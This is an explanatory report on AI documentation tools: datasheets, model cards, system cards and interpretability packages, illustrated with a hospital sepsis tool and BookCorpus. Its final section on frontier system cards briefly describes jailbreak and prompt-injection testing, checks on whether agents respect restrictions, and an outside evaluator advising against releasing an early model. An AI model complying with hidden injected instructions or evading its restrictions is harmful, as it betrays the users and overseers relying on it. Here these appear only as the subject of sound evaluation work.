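# What datasheets, model cards and interpretability packages can and cannot tell people about AI systems

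## What are these tools, and who are they for?

Datasheets, model cards and interpretability packages are tools for learning about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer a fixed set of questions about how they collected the data, what the data contain and how others should use them. A model card is a short structured report on a single model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Developers of finished AI products and of large general-purpose models often publish a longer document called a system card, which also covers safety tests and safeguards. "Documentation" refers to all such written disclosures. An interpretability package is open software that someone runs on a model to compute explanations of its outputs or display its inner workings. Datasheets, model cards and the best-known packages all date from the second half of the 2010s,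 but their inventors had different audiences in mind, which explains much of what each is useful for.

### One purchase, many questions

Many hospitals have had to decide whether to switch on a predictive AI tool, such as one that predicts sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Four in five of those hospitals had such tools from the company that sells them their records software. A hospital committee reviewing such a tool is therefore usually judging one that the hospital did not build.

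This report uses several technical terms. The model is a mathematical function that turns a patient's record into a risk score, using settings that the developer's software fits to past cases. Training data are the records used for that fitting, and test data are records the developer keeps back to check how well the model works on patients outside the training data. A feature is one input to the model, such as age or heart rate. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer is correct. A false positive is an alarm for a patient who does not have sepsis. A foundation model is a very large model that its developer trains on broad data and that companies then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT runs on one, and a hospital may use one in an assistant that drafts clinical notes.

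Accuracy alone can mislead a buyer. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis. A tool that never raises an alarm is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate even though it misses every case. The committee has to ask for more than one measure of performance, and for how each was produced.

CHAI, a US coalition that promotes common standards for health AI, brought 15 health systems together to compare what they ask vendors before buying. According to CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), their questions were very similar. They asked how the developer had validated the model, what evidence supported its performance, what its limitations were, how it would fit into clinical work, who would monitor it after deployment and what would happen if its performance changed.

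A datasheet would help the committee find out whether the training records came from hospitals like this one, who decided which past patients counted as having had sepsis, and what rule they used. If the records came from large city hospitals and the buyer is a rural hospital with 40 beds, the committee has a reason for caution before it looks at any test results.

The committee would turn to the model card for questions about the finished model, such as what the developer built the tool to do, which uses fall outside that purpose, what data the developer tested it on, what score sets off the alarm, and whether error rates differ between, say, older and younger patients.

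People use the interpretability package once the model is running, to find out why a particular patient scored so high. It might list a fast heart rate and a recent antibiotic order as the factors that raised the score most. A doctor would be wary of the antibiotic order, because it means a colleague already suspects an infection, so the alert may be too late to be useful. A committee could miss this problem even after reading the whole model card.

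Some of the questions are largely outside the scope of all these tools. The health systems in CHAI's exercise found that model cards covered much of the descriptive information they wanted, but that monitoring, incident response and the handling of vendors mattered just as much. They also reported spending two weeks to two months on each product, much of it chasing missing documents. CHAI runs a public registry of model cards, so it has an interest in that finding, though it states that the registry does not certify products. None of the tools establishes how well the model will work on the hospital's own patients, which is what the hospital most wants to know.

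### Three sources of knowledge, and how each goes wrong

Everything people know about an AI system comes from what its maker states, what software computes from the model, or what outsiders find by testing it. These sources can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to know which one a claim comes from.

Datasheets, model cards and system cards are usually statements by the maker. A maker can state something false, but can more easily fall into leaving things out or selecting flattering facts. The maker chooses the test data and the measures, has incomplete knowledge, and may have trade secrets to protect. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed model cards, says that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. It includes the developer's name on the card partly so that readers can infer conflicts of interest.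 *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) says that datasheets are not intended as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". A statement can also go out of date when the vendor updates the model but not the card.

Software that computes explanations does not depend on the maker's candor in this way, provided that the person running it has access to the model. But it is open to two other errors, which need different remedies. First, the explanation may be wrong about the model, because many methods approximate. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that techniques for showing which change to an input would have altered the outcome often relied on crude approximations or merely returned the nearest training case with a different result. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation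 matches what the model computes. Second, an explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. If a lender's model has picked up a chance pattern in old loans, a faithful explanation will show that pattern, and a reader may take it for a cause of default. A glassbox model, which is simple enough for a person to read its whole working directly, removes the need to approximate but can still pick up chance patterns.

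Outside testing can catch problems that the other sources miss. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a 2021 study in which University of Michigan researchers applied a sepsis model already in wide use to data from about 30,000 patients and estimated that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Feature scores for individual patients could not have shown this, because the finding depends on comparing many predictions with what later happened to the patients.

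A test's result holds for the patients, the version and the alarm setting that the testers used, and may not carry over to another hospital or to next year's update. Outsiders may also lack the access they need to test a system. *Auditing* means examining a system or a claim against stated criteria. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off in which external auditors may be more separate from the organization, while internal ones may know the system and its development in more detail.

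A hospital is also an outsider to its vendor's model, but it can run its own tests. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). The answers typically came from the chief information officer, and 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. Healthcare Dive reported that, in a *Health Affairs* study, hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals in larger systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's statements therefore tend to be the least equipped to check them.

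### Where the documents came from

The idea of a datasheet for data comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues argued that datasets need the same, because engineers build both components and datasets into larger systems that may behave very differently from their parts. They use capacitors as an example. One idealized mathematical model describes all capacitors, but real ones deviate from it in ways that matter more in some circuits than in others. Faults in data can spread through a system in a similar way. The same paper cites a test of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

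The analogy is looser in one respect, because machine learning had no equivalent of the international standards for making and testing electronic components when these proposals appeared. Close to 20,000 experts contribute to those standards, by the standards body's own count, and the sheet that comes with each component complements them. Someone reading a capacitor's sheet therefore has good reason to expect an agreed test behind each figure. Mitchell and colleagues remarked that machine learning had no standard stress tests either, so the field adopted this kind of document before it had the tests that make it informative in electronics.

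*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, names two main audiences, dataset creators and dataset consumers. A datasheet is meant to give consumers enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it, and to prompt creators to reflect. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans, and oppose automating the work because automation would remove the occasion to think. On this view, a datasheet can do some good even if nobody outside the organization reads it, though that good is hard for outsiders to observe. The version published in a computing magazine also lists policymakers, consumer advocates, investigative journalists, people whose data is in the dataset and people whom the resulting models may affect. It dates the first public draft to March 2018.

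Model cards followed within the year, from a team largely at Google that included Gebru. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a one- to two-page record accompany each released model, giving test results for each relevant group of people as well as the overall average. They meant the cards for a longer list of readers from the start, including developers choosing between models and affected individuals who might use a card "to pursue remedies".

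### Where the packages came from

Interpretability packages developed separately, as tools for data scientists. A data scientist who has trained a complicated model often cannot tell why it fails on certain inputs, and LIME and SHAP, Python packages from 2016 and 2017, offered a way to investigate. LIME works on any classifier that returns probabilities (*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, 2023), so users don't need to know how the model is built. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced a Microsoft package that drew on both LIME and SHAP and let users compare several methods through one interface. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues wrote that it was for "practitioners and researchers" and listed debugging and regulatory compliance among its uses. Users need to be able to write code and have access to the model.

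Practice at the time matched that design. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at roughly twenty organizations, many of which had used explanation methods, and found that the most common readers of explanations were machine-learning engineers checking their own models. Few explanations reached the people affected by a model's decisions. The sample was small and came mostly from members of one nonprofit network, so the study supports this general pattern better than any exact proportion. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, still cites Bhatt and colleagues on how engineers use these tools.

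### Who has to decide what

In this field, a stakeholder is anyone with an interest in an AI system, including people who build, buy, use, regulate or audit it and people affected by its decisions. The information each stakeholder needs depends on the choices they have to make.

| Stakeholder | Decision | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of datasets and models | Release, fix or retrain | Why does it fail on these cases, and have we reported what we should? |
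| Deployers, such as hospitals and lenders | Buy, switch on, keep or withdraw | Will it work on our patients or customers, and can we defend relying on it? |
| Staff who use the output | Follow or override it in this case | Why this score for this person? |
| Regulators | What to require, permit or penalize | Whom does it harm when it fails, and does it meet the rules? |
| Auditors | Whether a claim about the system holds | Can we check this without depending on the maker? |
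| Affected people | Accept, contest or seek a remedy | What decided my case, and what can I do about it? |

The same output can serve readers in several rows, but not equally well. At the lenders and other financial firms in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, loan officers looked at scores for how much each feature had counted toward a prediction. One company wanted explanations to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions. Internal risk and legal teams wanted to see whether small changes to an input caused large changes in the result, which can indicate an unstable model. That test is of little use to an applicant who has been refused a loan, and the risk team needs more than one applicant's explanation to approve a model.

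Individuals are in the weakest position. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for making the evidence behind AI answers visible, observes that they usually lack the audit functions that institutions maintain. Large, powerful audiences also differ in what they want to know. Investors want to know about a company's finances, and governments want to know about effects on society. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) concludes that no single report will satisfy all of them. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope.

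A current dispute in US health policy is about who uses model cards. Since January 2025, federal certification rules have required makers of hospital records software to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, in effect a compulsory model card. In October 2026 the responsible office finalized a rule that ends this requirement on December 28. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that one of the office's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Both sides may well be right about the facts, since 31 facts about a tool's development are little help to a nurse who has minutes to decide whether to act on one alert, but a committee with weeks to decide on a contract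 needs most of them.

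## What does a datasheet say about a dataset?

A datasheet covers the whole life of a dataset, from the reason for building it to the plan for maintaining it. The version that Gebru and colleagues published in 2021 has 50 questions in seven groups, plus a space in each group for other comments. More than half of the questions are in the two groups on what the data contain and how the makers collected them.

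### The seven groups

Gebru and colleagues explain what each group of questions is for and, in most cases, when the makers should answer them. The table gives one shortened question from each group and a mistake that a good answer could help prevent.

| Group | Sample question | When to answer | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset? | No stage given | Overlooking a funder's interest in the data |
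| Composition | Is this a sample and, if so, is it representative? | Read before collecting data, answer once collection is complete | Treating records from a few cities as a picture of the whole country |
| Collection process | Did someone observe each value, or infer it? | Read before collecting data, answer once collection is complete | Taking a guess, such as software's estimate of a person's age, for a fact |
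| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | How did the makers alter the raw data? | Read before this work starts, answer once it is complete | Using the data for a task that the alterations have ruled out |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the data? | No stage given | Building a system that treats some people unfairly |
| Distribution | Which license or terms of use apply? | Before sharing the data, even within the organization | Breaking a license without knowing it |
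| Maintenance | Will anyone correct errors, and how will users find out? | Before sharing the data | Relying on a version with faults that the makers have since fixed |

The 2020 draft by Gebru and colleagues covers motivation and uses with a general rule that makers should answer each group of questions during the relevant stage of the work. Reading the questions early matters because, for example, a team that first sees the one about consent a year later can only report that nobody asked for consent. Nine of the 50 questions apply only to data about people, which Gebru and colleagues interpret broadly to include any text that people wrote.

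The question of whether values were observed or inferred matters in the hospital example. If the developer used billing codes to work out which past patients had sepsis, the model has learned to predict billing codes, which may not match what a doctor would have found by examining the patients. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers whether and how they checked any inferred values.

Changes to the raw data can matter just as much. One common way to prepare text for a model is to count how often each word appears and discard the word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then become identical, so nobody can use the data for a task that depends on word order.

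Gebru and colleagues spent about two years revising the questions, and some of their changes show what companies are willing to write down. They tried early versions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams were less likely to answer questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. After lawyers reviewed the draft, Gebru and colleagues also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts. A datasheet may therefore state whether people received notice and gave consent, but readers have to judge for themselves whether the makers broke the law.

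Makers can also answer that they do not know. Gebru and colleagues prefer an incomplete datasheet to none. In their own example, for a well-known dataset that others had built, they answer several questions by saying that they do not know.

### A late datasheet for BookCorpus

In 2021, Bandy and Vincent worked through all the datasheet questions for BookCorpus, a collection of free ebooks, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. Other researchers, at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had downloaded the books years earlier from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own work, to train a model that could match scenes in films with passages in books. Others then used the collection for very different purposes, and by April 2021 it had helped to train more than thirty influential language models. These included several in OpenAI's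 GPT series and Google's BERT, which by then played a part in almost every English-language Google search.

These users had very little information about the data. The original description was a short paragraph and six statistics. It reported 11,038 books containing about 985 million words and 74 million sentences, and described them as "free books written by yet unpublished authors." Each book was supposed to be longer than 20,000 words, a minimum meant to filter out shorter and possibly noisier stories. The makers mentioned 16 genres and gave counts for three, the largest being romance with 2,865 books.

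The makers had stopped distributing the collection by the time Bandy and Vincent began. The two researchers obtained the files through a security flaw in the project's website, which they reported to the makers. They compared the files with BookCorpusOpen, a replacement that another developer had collected in 2020, and with their own list of all Smashwords books.

Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct, so the original figure overstates the number of different books by 54%. About 2,930 books appeared more than once, mostly twice, and six appeared five times. Bandy and Vincent accept that the repeats did not necessarily harm the original film project, but repeated text is a known concern in training language models, and the makers of some later datasets removed it. Some files also broke the length rule. There were 98 empty files and 655 with fewer than 20,000 words, which suggests that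 many books had been cut short.

A sentence stating that the book remained the author's copyrighted property and prohibiting its redistribution appeared 111 times in the books. A similar sentence appeared 109 times, and there were hundreds of other variations. Bandy and Vincent also found that 323 books that were free when the makers collected them now cost $930.18 in total. That is a minimum, because they could match only 2,680 of the 7,185 books to current listings. They concluded that, on a plain reading, distributing the collection violated the copyright terms of many books. They left the legal question to copyright experts, noting that courts have sometimes accepted a fair-use defense in related cases.

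An earlier version of the study, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), found that romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, against 18.0% and 16.0% of the two comparison sets. Readers could have worked out the BookCorpus figure from the makers' own counts, which listed 2,865 romance books out of 11,038. Bandy and Vincent added the comparison and explained why the imbalance might matter. Romance novels often contain explicit scenes, and a language model trained on them may produce similar text for people who never asked for it. Bandy and Vincent also point out that there is no correct mix of genres, so whether the imbalance is a fault depends on what someone wants to do with the data.

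They could not find out which of the original researchers had collected the books, what those people were paid, when they did the work or whether they kept the unprocessed files. They answered "likely no" to the question about ethical review, only because the original paper does not mention one. They also could not confirm that their files were the version Google had used for BERT. Outsiders with the files could count duplicates and search for copyright notices, but the missing answers were about what people had done and decided. The dataset's makers could probably have supplied most of those answers in an afternoon.

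A datasheet can also contain mistakes. Bandy and Vincent estimated that about 3,490 authors had written the books, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct result is about 3,200. The error is harmless, but it got into the published version of a careful study.

They found the duplicates by comparing files. The datasheet question about errors and redundancies gave them a reason to look, but it does not require anyone to check, and a maker who had never checked could have honestly answered "none that we know of."

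### What other formats add

Bandy and Vincent added some questions, including who had written the books and why. The standard questions are more about the people who assemble a dataset than the people whose words are in it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman had addressed this in 2018 with data statements, a format for describing language datasets. The first version had nine parts, including why the makers chose the texts, which varieties of a language the texts include, and the backgrounds of the speakers and of the annotators, who label the data. Data statements are meant to help readers judge whether a system built on one group's language will work for another's.

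*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) expanded the data statement format to 15 parts. The revision began with a three-day online workshop in 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets to document. Participants used a part meant for the quality of audio and video recordings to report errors in scanned text and broken links, so the team broadened it. The team then compared the revised format with datasheets question by question and filled further gaps.

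The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in 2018, copies the short, standard layout of the labels on packaged food. McMillan-Major and colleagues classify datasheets as documents for experts and the label as a document for non-experts too. The label also differs from datasheets in that its makers fill in some modules by hand and generate others with software, according to the survey of formats in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

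Google's version, the Data Card, addresses a problem common in large companies. *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) describes knowledge about a dataset as often spread across teams, individuals and time. Each card is arranged in rows by theme, with more detail from left to right, so a reader in a hurry can stop after the first block (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022, *Data Cards*). A planning worksheet from Google Research separates facts that anyone can easily get from the data, such as its size, from the rules and reasons that shaped the data, which nobody can learn from the data itself. BookCorpus shows how much the second kind of information matters, because Bandy and Vincent could not recover it.

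Unlike all these documents, which are mainly for people to read, Croissant is a format for software. It puts a dataset's name, license, files and structure into standard fields so that search engines can find the dataset and machine-learning tools can load it. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for information such as how people collected and labeled the data, known biases and sensitive personal information. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant compulsory for papers in its 2025 datasets track.

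Standard fields make it much easier to search thousands of datasets or to list those without a license, but they don't ensure that the entries are true. For example, someone could have entered "free books" for BookCorpus in good faith. McMillan-Major and colleagues deliberately did not design data statements for software to process, because they thought doing so would make the statements harder for people to read. They see the two as complementary because standard fields help users find a dataset and data statements help them understand it.

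Specialists have found gaps in the general questions too. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, reviewed 220 speech datasets and wrote extra questions about accents, dialects and speech impairments. A system trained on one way of speaking may mishear people who speak differently, and a datasheet that lists the language only as "English" would not reveal that risk. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that the main formats leave out security. A buyer may want to know, for instance, whether an attacker could have added corrupted examples to the training data. Appel proposes adding a security section to both datasheets and model cards.

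Each addition answers a real need, but it also gives makers more to write.

### Description without measurement

A dataset can be poor even if its maker has completed every part of the datasheet. Winata and colleagues object that the questions are open-ended and have no criteria for a good answer, so each reader has to judge quality alone. They add that conferences enforce their documentation rules unevenly, and that reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret what authors submit.

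Winata and colleagues propose an alternative called DataRubrics, a scheme for rating papers that present datasets. It has ten dimensions, including where the data came from, who labeled them, what instructions the labelers had and who checked the results. A rater chooses from defined categories, gives a reason and cites the passage that supports it. Either people or language models can do the rating, which matters to the team because conferences receive far more papers than experts can examine closely.

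They tried the scheme on 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS between 2022 and 2024, with one expert rating each paper and a second checking the ratings. When they re-examined 100 of the checked ratings with the help of a language model's answers, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from raters mistaking human-written labels for model-generated ones. So even experts given clear categories often misread how a dataset was made, although unclear papers may have caused some of the errors.

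DataRubrics also measures less than its name suggests, because raters must rely strictly on what the paper states. A high rating therefore means that the paper reports good quality control, and raters can award one without opening the data. A rater could have marked the BookCorpus paper down for its thin description, but could not have discovered the duplicates. Winata and colleagues' objection to datasheets applies in part to their own proposal.

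Winata and colleagues found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers were about equally likely to include guidelines for data collection. They take this as evidence that the conference's policy influences everyone who submits, but the same result could also occur if reviewers paid little attention to the guidelines when deciding what to accept.

### Decisions that the questions miss

Miceli and colleagues have a different complaint, which better measurement would not fix. They spent several weeks at each of two companies that collect and label images for computer-vision firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and did thirty interviews with data workers and computer-vision practitioners. The Buenos Aires company employed young people from slums at the minimum wage. The Sofia company worked with refugees from the Middle East and paid them per picture or label. Clients generally chose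 the categories, and unsure workers often deferred to their managers.

Datasheet questions touch on this work but reveal little about it. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset identifies groups of people, such as racial groups. Miceli and colleagues find that helpful but argue that readers can't learn from a list of racial categories what assumptions lie behind them or how much they simplify. The questions about who collected the data and how much they were paid also don't cover who could overrule whom. Of the six documentation efforts Miceli and colleagues compared, only one covered workplace hierarchies and only one covered the reasons for choosing a set of labels.

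Suppose a client asks a labeling company to sort photographs of faces into five racial groups. The workers disagree about many of them, a manager settles the disputes to meet a deadline, and the client later merges two of the groups. The datasheet could truthfully give the final groups, their sizes and the workers' pay. The process would look orderly to readers, who wouldn't know how many of the labels were the manager's guesses.

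Miceli and colleagues propose reflexive documentation, in which the people involved examine together how their positions, interests and assumptions shape the data. Their evidence comes from only two companies, where they had gone mainly to study general working practices, though their later interviews supported what they saw. They also found that people in the industry already regard documentation as a burden, which is a problem for their proposal. A more modest remedy comes from the data-statements workshop, where participants interviewed one another about their datasets. McMillan-Major and colleagues concluded that questions from an outsider were an effective way to draw out useful detail. An interviewer can ask what happened when the labelers disagreed, even if nobody thought to include that question on a form.

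### Data from the web

The questions work best when the makers chose what to collect and can remember why. Much of the text used to train large language models is instead copied automatically from the web, in amounts too large for any team to read. In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that people who assemble data from websites or social media may be unable to ask the writers for consent or learn who they are. They suggest using information about the whole group where it exists. For a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for example, figures exist for the workforce as a whole but not for each employee.

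Answering questions about the content of datasets this large takes research. Even for the 7,185 books in BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent could answer the question about offensive material only by searching for listed words and reading a sample of the results. They found 537,878 different sentences containing at least one of the words, which ranged from mild swearing to hateful slurs, but could not say how many of the sentences were a real problem. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus is a far larger dataset of web pages. Researchers who documented it after its release found that it contained more text from Google's patent website than from the English Wikipedia.

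The questions about uses and maintenance also become harder to answer. The maker of a general-purpose model can't list every task that its training data will serve, and a collection that changes daily has no fixed contents to describe. Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers of constantly changing data might report the number of records per second instead of a total. This would keep the datasheet up to date, but readers would learn little about what the records contain. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which is less detailed than a datasheet.

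Another difficulty is that the person who fills in the form may not have made the dataset. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, volunteers often upload collections that others built, and may not have access to the facts about them. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, designed the site's dataset template with this in mind. Blank sections are marked "More Information Needed," and anyone in the community can add to them later. This makes the gaps visible, but people who know the missing facts may never visit the page.

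### The cost to makers, and the case for reflection

Gebru and colleagues state that writing a datasheet will always take time, and that organizations will have to change their working methods and incentives to allow for it. Makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset. They may also be unable to check for bias, because that often requires information such as race or age, which privacy may prevent them from collecting. The 2020 draft adds that a datasheet may expose an organization to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. The makers do the work and take these risks, while many of the benefits go to users and to the people in the data, so a company acting only in its own interest has reason to write little.

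Poor documentation also harms machine-learning projects. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues cite a study of projects in India, East and West Africa and the United States, which identified insufficient documentation as a trigger for damaging data problems in 20% of 53 cases. The teams lost time working with the wrong data, and some had to abandon data altogether.

Gebru and colleagues believe that datasheets are worth the effort, but they do not measure the benefits or the effort. They say the main benefit for makers is that datasheets prompt them to reflect. If the makers of BookCorpus had read the questions about notice and consent before downloading the books, they might have contacted the writers or left out books whose first pages forbade redistribution. Either step would have improved the dataset before anyone read the datasheet.

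Reflection works this way only if the person answering the questions has the power to change the plan. A researcher building a small dataset does, but a worker in Sofia labeling pictures to a client's instructions does not, nor does a volunteer who uploads someone else's files. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues also warn that authors may describe a known harm to justify their work and then do nothing about it.

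There is little direct evidence on how answering a datasheet's questions affects the people who make datasets. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews in which 14 practitioners at one technology company answered questions from the datasheet, but the group was too small to show whether doing so leads to better datasets. The researcher Karen Boyd ran an experiment on people who were given a datasheet to read, so it doesn't show how writing one affects its author.

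## What does a model card say about a model?

A datasheet describes only the data. Developers use a model card to report the many further choices they made in training a model on those data, along with the test results. The format that Mitchell and colleagues presented in 2019 has nine sections, which they expected developers to adapt to their own models.

### The nine sections

The card opens with model details, including who built the model, its version, its license and where to send questions. In the intended use section, the developer lists the tasks and users the model is for and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues compare these exclusions to warning labels on food and toys. The maker of a sepsis tool might write that nobody should use it on children, because its training data included only adult records.

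The next four sections explain what the developer tested and on what data. "Factors" lists things that could change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the instrument that captured the input, and surroundings such as poor light in a photograph. "Metrics" gives the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the score above which the model's answer counts as a yes. "Evaluation data" names the test datasets and explains why the developer chose them. Mitchell and colleagues would like the same detail in "Training data", but they accept that a company may be unable to share it, and in that case they ask for a basic breakdown of who or what is in the data.

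The results themselves come under quantitative analyses. Ethical considerations and a section for caveats and recommendations complete the card.

### Why one average is not enough

The quantitative analyses section is the core of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report results separately for each relevant group or condition, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. Most of the other sections support this one, because developers have to name the groups, choose the measures and find test data with enough people from each group.

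Suppose a hospital tool is right about 882 of 900 city patients (98%) and 68 of 100 rural patients (68%). That makes 950 of 1,000 overall, so the developer can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Yet rural patients are a tenth of the people served and suffer 32 of the 50 errors. If accuracy for rural patients fell to 58%, overall accuracy would fall by only one point, to 94%. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy also has little reason to help rural patients, because a one-point improvement among city patients raises it nine times as much as the same improvement among rural patients.

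A model card that reports accuracy separately by sex and by age can miss differences between combinations of the two. For example, a model might be right about 90% of younger men, 98% of younger women, 98% of older men and 90% of older women. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 94% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. The card would show no differences, although the error rate is five times as high for older women as for older men. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for results on combinations of factors as well as on each factor alone.

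They also ask for more than accuracy, because a model can be wrong in different ways. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, they suggest four error rates:

| Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of the cases that are really "no", the share the model calls "yes" |
| False negative rate | Of the cases that are really "yes", the share the model misses |
| False discovery rate | Of the cases the model calls "yes", the share that are really "no" |
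| False omission rate | Of the cases the model calls "no", the share that are really "yes" |

People disagree about which of these matters most. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operator may worry most about missed detections and the people being watched about false alarms. Their sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, reports all four rates by age and sex. When the model reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed men's real smiles more often than women's.

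Another sample card covers a Google tool for detecting toxic comments. The developers tested it by putting words for different identities into the same sentences, and an early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did much better. Developers can therefore also use separate results to find what to fix.

The main practical difficulty is that small groups give uncertain results. If the tool is right for 68% of 100 rural patients, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 59% to 77%, which is still clearly worse than 98%. If it were right for seven of only ten rural patients, the interval would run from about 35% to 93%, and the developer could say very little about its accuracy for this group.

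### From models to systems

IBM researchers led by Matthew Arnold proposed FactSheets at about the same time as model cards. They thought that documents about single models or datasets covered too little, so a FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models. It covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The researchers borrowed the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in industries such as telecommunications already used to declare that a product met a given standard. Like the electronics datasheets that inspired datasheets for datasets, these declarations relied on standards that AI mostly lacked.

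The difference between a model and a service matters to users because a card for the model alone would not describe the service well. A chatbot may combine a language model with filters that block some requests and answers, and with instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Two companies can build very different products from the same model.

OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. They were largely about how people might misuse the systems and what the company had done to prevent it. OpenAI also declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had put together the training data, citing competition and safety. The new format therefore covered safeguards in much more detail but left out some of the basic facts that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted at the top of the page. Anthropic later adopted the name "system card", while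 Google kept "model card" for similar documents.

### What frontier developers publish

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to be one or two pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers. Reading it takes about two hours. Length has varied greatly between companies. In spring 2025, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120.

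Most of the GPT-6 Astra card is about safety tests. OpenAI reports how the model handles requests for help with violence or self-harm, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), whether it respects restrictions when working as an agent, and whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. In the chapter on safe answers, OpenAI mostly breaks down results by type of harm. The clearest exception is a set of tests for users under 18.

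Readers need to know how OpenAI built each test before they can interpret the scores. OpenAI assembled one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and ran the tests without the filters that protect the finished product. It explains that the resulting error rates are higher than users would normally see. Its own policies also determine what counts as a safe answer. Readers can use these scores to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier OpenAI models in the same table, but not with Claude or Gemini. OpenAI even advises against comparing them with scores in its own previous cards, because the tests and the grading change.

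The choice of measure can also change how safe a model looks. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. A model that resisted 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A company could make the same model look secure or fragile by choosing which of these correct figures to report. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, OpenAI reports an average instead of the stricter measure. That average rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. This is a large improvement but may not be enough for someone whose agent reads thousands of untrusted pages.

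OpenAI ran most of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card itself. The card's contents pages give a rough idea of the balance between its own tests and outside ones. The chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model acts as its developer intends, runs from page 20 to page 43. Outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organization Apollo Research begin on page 41. OpenAI also worked with the security company Gray Swan on prompt injection tests. A short outside section can still contain important evidence. Anthropic's 2025 card reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic changed before release.

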